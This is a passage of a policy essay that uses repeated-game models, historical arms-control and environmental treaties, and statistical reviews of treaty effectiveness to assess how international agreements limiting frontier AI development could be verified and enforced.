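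If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states in this model could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat and even if monitoring was imperfect. Deals are difficult because inspections also expose other secrets at the same site. If security falls quickly as transparency rises, no level of transparency satisfies both states. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in arms races, including the Cold War, that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

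They expect the trade-off to be worst for capabilities that are small, quick to produce or hard to tell from civilian ones, and for closed states whose military runs the relevant sites. AI is a mixed case because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, which are hard to hide, but the same chips serve hospitals, banks and armies. An inspector who learns what the chips are computing may also see trade secrets or military projects. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add in *Dual Use Deception* that states do not want to limit the valuable civilian uses of such technology.

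A method that proved compliance without exposing anything else would ease the trade-off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines several, though many of the technologies do not exist yet or lack serious testing. Until they work, models like Gan's are probably too optimistic, because Gan includes the financial cost of monitoring but not the secrets it reveals.

### A long future makes bargaining harder

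The repeated game begins after the rivals have chosen an agreement. In Fearon (1998), *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, two states must first settle which of two deals to adopt. Both prefer either deal to none, but each favours a different one and holds out, hoping the other will give way. Once they agree, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a state that cheats goes unpunished for a while, after which cooperation ends for good.

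A longer future makes enforcement easier for the reason derived above. But it also makes the better deal more valuable, because the winner enjoys it for longer, and reduces the loss from waiting. Fearon's formula shows how long the resulting delay can be. Suppose one deal splits the benefits 0.75 to 0.25, the other reverses the shares, and each side loses 0.25 on the same scale for every year without a deal. If neither side gives way at once and both discount the future at 10% a year, the expected delay is five years. At 5%, it is ten years.

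A limit on frontier AI would involve such a choice. A freeze at current levels preserves the leader's advantage, while a common ceiling above both sides' current levels lets the follower catch up. This choice would matter more in a permanent agreement than in a two-year one with a date for renegotiation. The shorter agreement should therefore be quicker to reach, which is important because the technology changes every few months and ten years of bargaining would be of little use. However, the incentive to comply would weaken as the agreement neared its end.

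Lopsided deals are also harder to enforce in Fearon's model, because the state with the worse share has less to lose by cheating. It will tolerate a smaller share if having no agreement would hurt it badly. Governments that expect a deal to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain seriously, so long talks without progress can mean either that both sides take the deal seriously or that neither does.

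### Agreements among many states

When more than two states are involved, some can benefit from an agreement without joining it. The economist Scott Barrett worked out the consequences for environmental treaties. In a simplified example with invented numbers, each of ten countries can adopt a safety measure that costs it 2.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten adopt it, each has a net gain of 7.5.

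But only three will stay in an agreement. With three members, each gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other two would each lose 0.5 and would stop too, so nobody leaves. With four members, each gets 1.5, but a member that left would get 3, because the other three would carry on. The seven outsiders do better than the three members, and most of the possible benefit is lost. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found in two models that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the problem.

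In theory, the threat of punishment could keep every state in an agreement, since threats can sustain almost any outcome of a repeated game if the players are patient enough. However, Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, objects that states can renegotiate. Once cheating is discovered, all sides would rather return to restraint than race for ever, and a state that expects this will not fear the threat. Two states can avoid this problem if the cheat holds back alone for a time while the other side races, a punishment that the injured state has no wish to renegotiate. In the example above, one such round is enough if cheating is always detected and d is at least two thirds. Barrett points out that with three or more states, there may be no self-enforcing treaty that achieves full cooperation.

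He also found that cooperation is often hardest when it would bring the largest gains, since large gains call for harsh penalties, which usually hurt those who impose them. Some penalties avoid this problem. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), he describes how the World Trade Organization allowed the EU to retaliate against unlawful American steel tariffs. The EU prepared tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the EU's took effect. Barrett concludes that a treaty must attract members, make them comply and demand a substantial change at the same time.

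The small number of leading developers is an advantage for agreements on frontier AI. An agreement between the United States and China would be close to the two-player case. A European treaty that neither of them joined would resemble the three-member agreement above, because the most important states would be outside it and benefit from its members' caution. The advantage would also shrink if falling costs let dozens of states train dangerous models.

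### Why states mostly keep their treaties

States comply with most of their treaties, although few treaties specify penalties. In *On Compliance*, the legal scholars Chayes and Chayes (1993) attribute most breaches to ambiguous wording, governments that lack the means to keep their promises, or social and economic changes beyond governments' control. They think deliberate cheating is rare. On this view, states should clarify rules, help struggling parties and talk through disputes rather than rely on sanctions, which are costly and which only powerful states can impose.

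In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states choose which treaties to sign. They compared the compliance record to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces. Judging a treaty requires knowing its depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway.

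They illustrated the point with two states that would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5%, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37%. Their historical examples fit this pattern. The early nuclear arms treaties left existing plans mostly intact, while the large reductions in trade barriers in the 1990s came with a nearly automatic right to retaliate. They also found deliberate cheating on the ambitious naval treaty of the 1920s.

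Downs and colleagues concede that several deep arms treaties from the late Cold War and after had little formal enforcement. They suspect that the Soviet collapse had already changed what governments wanted, so the treaties were less deep than they look. They may be right, but this explanation also shows how hard their theory is to refute.

Barrett thinks both camps neglect participation. A state can usually leave a treaty lawfully, so a penalty for breaking the rules has little effect unless there is also one for staying out. Any threat strong enough to keep a state in the treaty will also deter it from the smaller offence of breaking the rules.

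The advice of Chayes and Chayes suits an AI treaty on reporting accidents or labelling content, because such a treaty would require little that governments do not already want. Poorer states may lack the experts to supervise companies, and governments will interpret a phrase like "frontier model" differently. A limit on the most capable models, however, would make the leading states give up something they are now spending heavily to get, so a good compliance record under other treaties gives little reason to expect compliance with this one.

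### What happens when people play

Laboratory experiments broadly support the theory of repeated games. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had students play many repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. Cooperation died away as players gained experience when the theory ruled out lasting cooperation, but it flourished only sometimes when the theory allowed it. Meeting a threshold like d ≥ 1/(1 + p) is therefore necessary but not sufficient, so an agreement needs a margin above it.

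Role-playing games are less controlled but closer to the subject. In *Intelligence Rising*, participants act for governments and AI companies as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would last. Races destabilised the simulated world, cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

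These sessions are useful for finding problems that a two-by-two table omits, such as the theft of a model from the leading side. They cannot be used to estimate how likely a real agreement would be to survive, because the facilitators' observations do not come from a controlled experiment, the designers chose how fast AI advances and how dangerous it is, and no participant answers to an army or an electorate.

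### The assumptions that decide the result

In these models, whether restraint holds depends largely on how bad a race would be, how long cheating would stay hidden, and how large a lead must be to be decisive. Engineers can estimate how long cheating would stay hidden. The size of a decisive lead is also partly a technical question, but nobody can test it safely. A president and a defence minister may disagree about how bad a race would be, and governments have reasons to misstate their view.

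The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker, but a new leader may drop a predecessor's agreement, and a company may hide its work from its own government. Leadership transitions and social unrest can also create opportunities for arms control between adversaries, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

Racing can be stable even when restraint is too, because in the repeated game a government that expects its rival to race does best by racing as well, whatever the values of p and d. Gan's model has the same feature. These models can show that an agreement would last once both sides trusted it, but not how they would come to trust it. Negotiations, small-scale inspections or a frightening accident could all plausibly change their expectations.

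False alarms receive too little attention. Gan assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent state, as do Coe and Vaynman. But inspectors would sometimes make false accusations when chips serve many purposes. If each round carried a 5% chance of a false accusation, an agreement that ended at the first accusation would last 20 rounds on average, even if nobody cheated. Negotiators therefore need a fast procedure for checking accusations before anyone retaliates, because a real cheat gets further ahead while the check is under way.

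## How rival states have enforced earlier treaties

Governments with opposed political systems have signed binding agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Compliance has ranged from the supervised destruction of thousands of missiles to a huge secret weapons programme run by one signatory.

### Nuclear inspections in Iraq and North Korea

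Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, five nuclear-armed states promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other parties promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return the treaty entitles them to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they do not divert uranium or plutonium to weapons. If the agency's board finds that a state has broken its inspection agreement, it reports that state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of the same five nuclear-armed states vetoes them.

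Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it began a secret nuclear weapons programme. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, some of the work went on at sites the IAEA was inspecting, in buildings next to the ones it visited. The IAEA discovered the programme only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War. The Security Council then gave inspectors sweeping powers, which no undefeated great power would accept, and they dismantled the programme.

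In 2003 the inspectors reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, partly on the claim that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, and found no stockpiles. Good inspections do not prevent a war over a false accusation if the accuser distrusts the inspectors.

The failure before 1991 led to stricter inspections elsewhere. The IAEA's *Additional Protocol* explains that the agency had been good at checking declared material but poorly equipped to find undeclared material. The agency started using environmental samples and satellite images, and in 1997 it approved a model agreement that gives inspectors access to a country's whole fuel cycle, from mines to waste. By March 2023, 141 states had such an agreement in force. Signing is voluntary, so a government planning to cheat can refuse, though refusing attracts suspicion.

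North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but let full inspections begin only in 1992. Inspectors noticed a problem within months. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), the agency's analyses pointed to undeclared plutonium, and North Korea then refused access to two suspected waste sites. In 1993 the IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council, which merely called on North Korea to comply.

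In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its reactors in exchange for new ones and deliveries of fuel oil. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a separate programme to enrich uranium. The oil deliveries stopped, and in December North Korea cut the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled the inspectors.

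In January 2003 North Korea became the first party to announce its withdrawal from the NPT, according to the International Peace Institute (2010). The next month, the IAEA's board again reported the country to the Security Council (PBS NewsHour, *IAEA Sends North Korea Nuclear Issue to U.N. Security Council*, 2003). The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that North Korea may now have about 60 warheads and material for at least 30 more, according to DW.

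Inspectors raised the alarm about 14 years before North Korea's first nuclear test, but the response failed. China resisted heavy sanctions on its neighbour, and an attack would have risked a war in which North Korean artillery could shell Seoul.

The NPT's wider record is better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and nine have them today. The treaty's contribution is uncertain, because many parties never wanted nuclear weapons and others relied on American protection. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes, so enforcement sometimes came from an ally rather than a rival.

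### Missile treaties between Washington and Moscow

The first American-Soviet limits on nuclear forces, in 1972, relied on satellites because the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors. Satellites exposed one serious breach, a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The United States complained about it in the 1980s. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down.

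The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, each side confirmed the other's declared inventory, watched the missiles being destroyed and could return to declared sites at short notice. Each could also monitor the gates of a missile plant on the other's territory for up to 13 years. The Federation of American Scientists records that up to 30 inspectors lived outside the plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and up to 30 outside the one at Magna, Utah. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

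In 1979 NATO offered the Soviet Union talks while preparing to station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, and Moscow accepted a complete ban on such missiles only in 1987, two years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Some historians credit the American missiles and others credit Gorbachev. Because both came before the agreement, this case alone doesn't show which one led to it.

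The INF Treaty depended on European governments that were not parties to it. As *Implementing the INF-Treaty* points out, inspectors needed the consent of the third countries where many of the missiles stood. West Germany also promised to scrap 72 missiles of its own, which removed an obstacle in the talks. A European country that hosts data centres or makes chip equipment could play a similar part in an AI agreement between the United States and China.

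The INF Treaty's inspection rights ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019) explains that Russia allegedly tested the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which was legal for a weapon intended for ships or aircraft, and at a shorter range from a mobile launcher. Each test was lawful by itself, but together they would have allowed Russia to develop a banned weapon. Russia denied any breach and made accusations of its own. Talks, penalties on companies and American research on a similar missile did not change Russia's position, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. President Trump also cited China's missiles, which the treaty did not cover. A treaty between two rivals can therefore become less attractive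 because of what a third country builds.

New START, the last American-Russian nuclear treaty, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads from 2018. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) reports 328 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications by February 2023. The system worked well for almost a decade. Then both governments paused inspections because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and inspections never resumed. In August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, Russia refused an American inspection, saying that travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States.

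In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START but promised to stay within the treaty's limits. Its foreign ministry said that American hostility amounted to a "fundamental change of circumstances", a ground for suspension that the Vienna Convention allows only in narrow conditions. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, but no court had the power to decide. The United States then withheld its own data and later its notifications, which it called lawful and reversible countermeasures. Russia did not return to compliance. The Deep Cuts Commission (2023), a group of arms control experts, judged that each side could still count the other's missiles and bombers from a distance but would grow less sure how many warheads they carried.

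New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the main limits for another year without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Trump said the proposal sounded like a good idea but let the treaty lapse without accepting it. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Lavrov said a week after the treaty expired that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. If both do so, the limits will survive for a time as a self-enforcing arrangement without legal force or inspectors.

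No replacement is in sight. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) called this "woefully insufficient" and noted that no negotiations had begun. Usable stockpiles had started to grow before the treaty ended. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimated them at 9,745 warheads worldwide in January 2026, about 130 more than a year earlier.

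### Chemical weapons and the case of Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons and has 193 parties. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verify the destruction of stockpiles and visit civilian chemical plants. By July 2023 the parties had destroyed all the chemical agents they had declared, roughly 72,000 tonnes. Western governments helped pay to destroy Russia's declared stockpile, which was the largest.

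Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory. No party did so in the convention's first 25 years. A government that demands an inspection risks a diplomatic defeat if the inspectors find nothing, and may face a demand in return. Destroying a declared stockpile also proves little about whether a state has kept a small hidden one. British authorities concluded that Russian agents had used a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, a few months after the OPCW had certified that all of Russia's declared stockpile was gone.

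Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. The United States had prepared the strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people that August. Russia, Syria's ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria agreed, and by mid-2014 it had shipped out about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

Syria had not given up all its chemical weapons. In April 2017 its air force attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin. The United States fired missiles at the airbase the planes had come from, and Russia later vetoed renewing the international team that had held Syria responsible. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty for a government fighting a civil war. Inspectors gained better access only after that government fell in December 2024.

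The deal still removed most of Syria's chemical arsenal during a war, which air strikes alone would probably not have achieved. It worked while Syria faced both a credible threat of force and pressure from Russia, its main ally. When Russia began to shield Syria, the convention's penalties were too weak to force Syria to comply.

### A biological weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspection system. A party that suspects another of violating it can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

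The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, then greatly expanded its own weapons programme in secret. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many in institutes that appeared civilian, and prepared to produce anthrax, plague and smallpox in large quantities. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western intelligence learned the programme's real size from a scientist who defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

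According to former participants, Soviet officials assumed that the United States was cheating too. The United States had in fact ended its offensive programme in 1969, but without inspections it could not prove this to the Soviet Union.

The parties negotiated an inspection system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It objected that inspectors would fail to catch cheats but might expose the secrets of American biotechnology companies and defence laboratories. This is the trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's model, and it is acute in biology because a small laboratory can make a dangerous pathogen with the same equipment used to make vaccines.

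### The ozone treaty's trade rules and payments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member state has ratified it, and the parties have phased out almost 99% of the substances it covers.

States outside the Montreal Protocol had a strong reason to join. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them from 1993, so a country that stayed out would lose both customers and suppliers. Barrett considers this kind of penalty for non-participation essential. The trade bans also cost the parties little, since their own producers gained from the loss of foreign competition.

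The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals and, from 1990, a fund that covers the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. China and India, which had stayed out of the original agreement, joined soon after the parties created the fund. When Russia reported in the 1990s that it could not meet its deadlines, the other parties restricted its exports and donors paid its factories to stop production, which they did in 2000.

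Industry had an unusual interest in the Montreal Protocol's success. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, the American firm DuPont, expected to sell the replacements.

The Montreal Protocol relies on national reports rather than international inspectors, but anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell. The cheating had given nobody a military advantage, so the Chinese government could stop it without weakening itself against a rival.

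### The Iran deal and the automatic return of sanctions

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six powers was a political commitment rather than a treaty. The Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231, which gave legal force to the provisions on UN sanctions. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of this enriched uranium. That level is suitable for power plants, while weapons usually require about 90%. The IAEA received wide access, with a procedure to settle disputes over suspicious sites within 24 days. In return, the six powers lifted sanctions.

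The agreement's most original part was "snapback", the automatic return of UN sanctions. It worked as follows:

1. Any participant could notify the Security Council that another was seriously failing to perform its commitments.
2. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief from sanctions.
3. If it did not, the old sanctions returned.

Russia or China could normally veto UN Security Council sanctions on Iran. Under the snapback provision of the 2015 nuclear deal, the Council would instead vote on whether to continue sanctions relief, so neither country could use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

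The United States was the first participant to abandon the Iran nuclear deal, in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. American sanctions then drove European companies out of Iran, and the EU could not provide the trade Iran had expected. The agreement contained no way to penalise the United States for leaving. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, restricted inspections in 2021 and eventually enriched uranium to 60%. When the United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions in 2020, most of the Security Council refused to recognise the request because the United States had left the agreement.

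In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, the process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, calling Iran's violations "clear and deliberate", according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran resumed talks, met its inspection duties and dealt with its enriched uranium, but no agreement followed. On 19 September the Security Council rejected a resolution to continue sanctions relief by nine votes to four, as Massoud (2025) reported in *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran*. Six earlier UN resolutions, which included an arms embargo and asset freezes, applied again from 27 September.

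The mechanism worked as designed, but Iran did not give way. It moved to suspend a recent arrangement with the IAEA, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Russia had argued before the vote that there were "no legal or political or procedural reasons" for snapback, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Both Russia and China refused to recognise the result. A veto cannot block an automatic penalty, but states that reject the penalty can still trade with the target. Iran was also already under heavy American sanctions, so the UN measures added less than they would have in 2015.

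The military attacks disrupted the inspections. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

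In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would go ahead. Tehran insisted that they would happen only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). By November inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites, and Iran's highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The bombing destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, but it also caused inspectors to lose track of the material that matters most for a bomb.

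### Features of the agreements that worked

The agreements differed in five features that plausibly affected how well they worked.

| Agreement | Few producers | Countable items | Inspections that states accepted | Substitutes | Payments or other benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Few states make weapons material | Declared material, but not hidden plants | Yes, in most states | Protection by an ally, for some | Civilian nuclear technology |
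| INF Treaty | Two states | Yes | Until 2001 | Missiles on ships and aircraft | None |
| New START | Two states | Yes | Until 2020 | Little need, as both kept large arsenals | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No | Large stockpiles, but not small ones | Routine inspections only | Conventional weapons | Help with destruction |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | No | None | Other weapons | None |
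| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes, through trade data and air samples | None needed | New chemicals | Fund for poorer states |
| Iran agreement | One state under limits | Yes | In full until 2021 | Imported reactor fuel | Relief from sanctions |

The Montreal Protocol, the most successful agreement, had every advantage, including a way to check compliance without entering factories, while the Biological Weapons Convention had almost none. Countable items seem especially important because they let governments ask for less access. Inspectors under the INF Treaty needed to count and measure missiles but had no right to see how they worked.

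Payments helped most where a state could not easily afford compliance, as with Russia's CFC factories. But the recipient can resume the forbidden activity when the payments stop, as North Korea did when it restarted its reactors after the oil deliveries ended. Penalties worked best when they were ready in advance and did not hurt the states imposing them. Penalties that needed a new Security Council decision usually came late or not at all.

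A treaty with favourable features can still collapse. The INF Treaty had few parties, countable missiles and the most thorough inspections of its time, but it collapsed when US-Russian relations worsened and China's missile force grew. The table leaves out shared values because they explain little in these cases. The Soviet Union was a one-party state both when it destroyed missiles under American supervision and when it hid its anthrax weapons.

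### How much a few cases can prove

The INF Treaty shows that bitter rivals can accept foreign inspectors at their military bases and factory gates, and the snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal shows that states can write a penalty that no veto can block. These cases establish that such arrangements are possible, but statistical studies are needed to estimate how often they succeed.

Seven agreements are also too few to separate the effects of the five features from one another, or from the effects of luck and leadership. Nobody knows, for example, how many countries would have joined the Montreal Protocol if it had kept its trade restrictions but lacked its fund. The table also omits the many negotiations that failed, so it probably makes treaties between rivals look easier to conclude than they are.

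Undiscovered violations also make treaties look more successful than they are. In 1990 Iraq would have counted as a success for nuclear inspections, and in 1988 many observers would have said the same of the Soviet Union and the biological weapons ban. Some treaties that look successful today may have been breached without anyone discovering it. This problem is smallest for the destruction of declared missiles, which inspectors watched, and largest for bans on activities that can be hidden in a small building.

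### Whether AI resembles nuclear technology

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee efforts to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the British research institute Chatham House replied the same year that the nuclear governance model would not work for AI. Their disagreement is easier to judge by taking the features of nuclear governance one at a time.

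The small number of producers is a good argument for comparing AI chips with uranium. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and they depend on lithography machines that so far only the Dutch company ASML sells. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this narrow supply chain as easier to monitor than secret data centres. Weapons-grade uranium is similarly hard to make, so the NPT could concentrate on a few kinds of plant. But the comparison will weaken if more countries learn to make the chips, or if better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

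The INF Treaty banned the missiles it covered entirely, so finding a single one proved a violation. Inspectors can count AI chips too, but the chips are legal, so inspectors also have to establish what they are computing. Enrichment plants are a closer parallel because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Inspectors at those plants can measure the uranium itself, whereas a forbidden training run leaves no comparable physical trace in the chip once it is over.

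*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that developers could also split one large training run across several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. This resembles the alleged Russian missile tests, which were each lawful alone but forbidden in combination. An AI treaty would therefore need rules for counting related activities together.

A more basic difference between AI models and uranium is that a developer can hand over a model and still keep a perfect copy on a few disks. Limits on training can still work as limits on enrichment do, by stopping the dangerous product before it exists. A treaty that required states to destroy existing models would be closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, because a government can regrow a biological weapon from a hidden vial.

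Data centre inspections may meet the same resistance as the rejected biological inspection system, since AI companies guard their methods at least as closely as biotechnology companies do. In a 2023 report on the lessons of nuclear verification for AI, Mauricio Baker concluded that states could reduce the difficulties of verification to levels that arms control had managed before, but only if they prepared, notably by developing inspection methods that protect secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which he later wrote with colleagues, applies to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. The nuclear precedent is much less relevant if dangerous systems need far less computing power than that.

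Some uses of frontier models have substitutes. A hospital, for example, may do just as well with a smaller system built to read scans. But a government that wants the most capable model in order to outperform its rivals cannot get the same advantage from a weaker one, just as no other weapon fully replaced the atomic bomb for North Korea.

Payments could persuade countries that do not lead in AI to join a treaty. Offering them access to chips and models would resemble the NPT's offer of civilian nuclear technology, and excluding them from trade in those goods would resemble the Montreal Protocol's main penalty. Neither would have much influence on the United States or China, which already have their own models and large markets. Each could instead offer to restrain itself in return for the other's restraint, as in the missile treaties.

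The best argument against comparing AI treaties to nuclear arms control is that cheating on an AI treaty might matter more. When each side had more than a thousand deployed warheads, a few dozen hidden ones would not have decided a nuclear war, so governments could accept imperfect inspections. A secret AI project might give one side a decisive advantage before anyone reacted. Governments also negotiated nuclear treaties knowing what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, whereas they still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is.

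Treaties can also adapt too slowly for AI. The IAEA approved its stronger inspections six years after discovering Iraq's programme, and six years ago ChatGPT had not yet been released to the public. An AI agreement could give a technical body the power to revise the limits without a new treaty. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol lets its parties tighten the schedule for chemicals already under control without a new round of ratifications.

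The nuclear record is more encouraging for less ambitious AI agreements. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet government at first kept silent while fallout drifted across Europe. By September, governments from both blocs had negotiated a treaty requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and it entered into force in October. The treaty did not require states to give up weapons or admit inspectors, and every government could imagine the next accident affecting its own country.

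## What statistical studies find about treaties and sanctions

The broadest attempt to measure the effects of treaties across many agreements is a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It concluded that most treaties outside trade and finance had failed to produce their intended effects.

### A review of 224 studies

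Hoffman's team searched 11 databases and found 224 studies that statistically estimated a treaty's effects, according to Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Poirier explained in the Nautilus interview *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these studies reported their results in enough detail to combine, and that the team analysed 53 treaties.

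The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, so the team made the results comparable by converting each one to a Z-statistic. This is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. If a treaty cut pollution by an estimated 6% and the standard error was 3 percentage points, Z would be 2. The team then averaged the results for each subject. Trade and finance treaties had positive effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security, the team could not distinguish the average effect from zero.

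A Z-statistic depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. With four times as much data, the same 6% cut would have a standard error of about 1.5 and a Z of 4. Trade economists often have many thousands of observations, so trade treaties may have higher Z-statistics partly because there is more data on them. But *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* also supports the trade result. It combined 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on the World Trade Organization and its predecessor and found a significant positive average effect, although the estimates varied widely and some were negative.

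The results for other subjects are less conclusive than the word "failed" suggests. *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered* (Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues, 2022) examined more than 16,000 statistical tests and found that the median analysis had only about a 10% chance of detecting a real effect. Combining studies improves the odds, but *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, acknowledges that some treaties lack rigorous studies. It names the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child as the treaty with the most harmful effects, including an increase in child labour. Every UN member except the United States has ratified that convention, so researchers have almost no countries outside it to compare with those that joined.

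Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice associated with better results. Poirier defined an enforcement mechanism as a specific sanction or consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority can deliver. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The team had planned to compare treaties by enforcement in its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so it did not pick out this pattern afterwards. However, governments that accept penalties may be those that intend to comply anyway. Adding penalties to a draft might drive other governments away rather than improve their behaviour.

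The review found the largest effects in studies that measured from signature, much smaller effects in those that measured from ratification, and none in those that measured from entry into force. Hoffman and Poirier infer that negotiating and signing a treaty may influence governments more than the legal obligation does. Another possible explanation is that governments sign when they have already decided to change.

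### Changing behaviour or attracting the willing

Selection bias arises when the states that join a treaty already differ from those that stay out. Suppose 100 states can join a treaty that requires safety tests for AI models. Fifty are cautious, and 90% of them test their models. The other fifty are careless, and only 20% of them test. The treaty changes nobody's behaviour, but cautious states are more likely to join, so members test more often than non-members.

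| | Cautious states | Careless states | Share that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40, of which 36 test | 10, of which 2 test | 38 of 50, or 76% |
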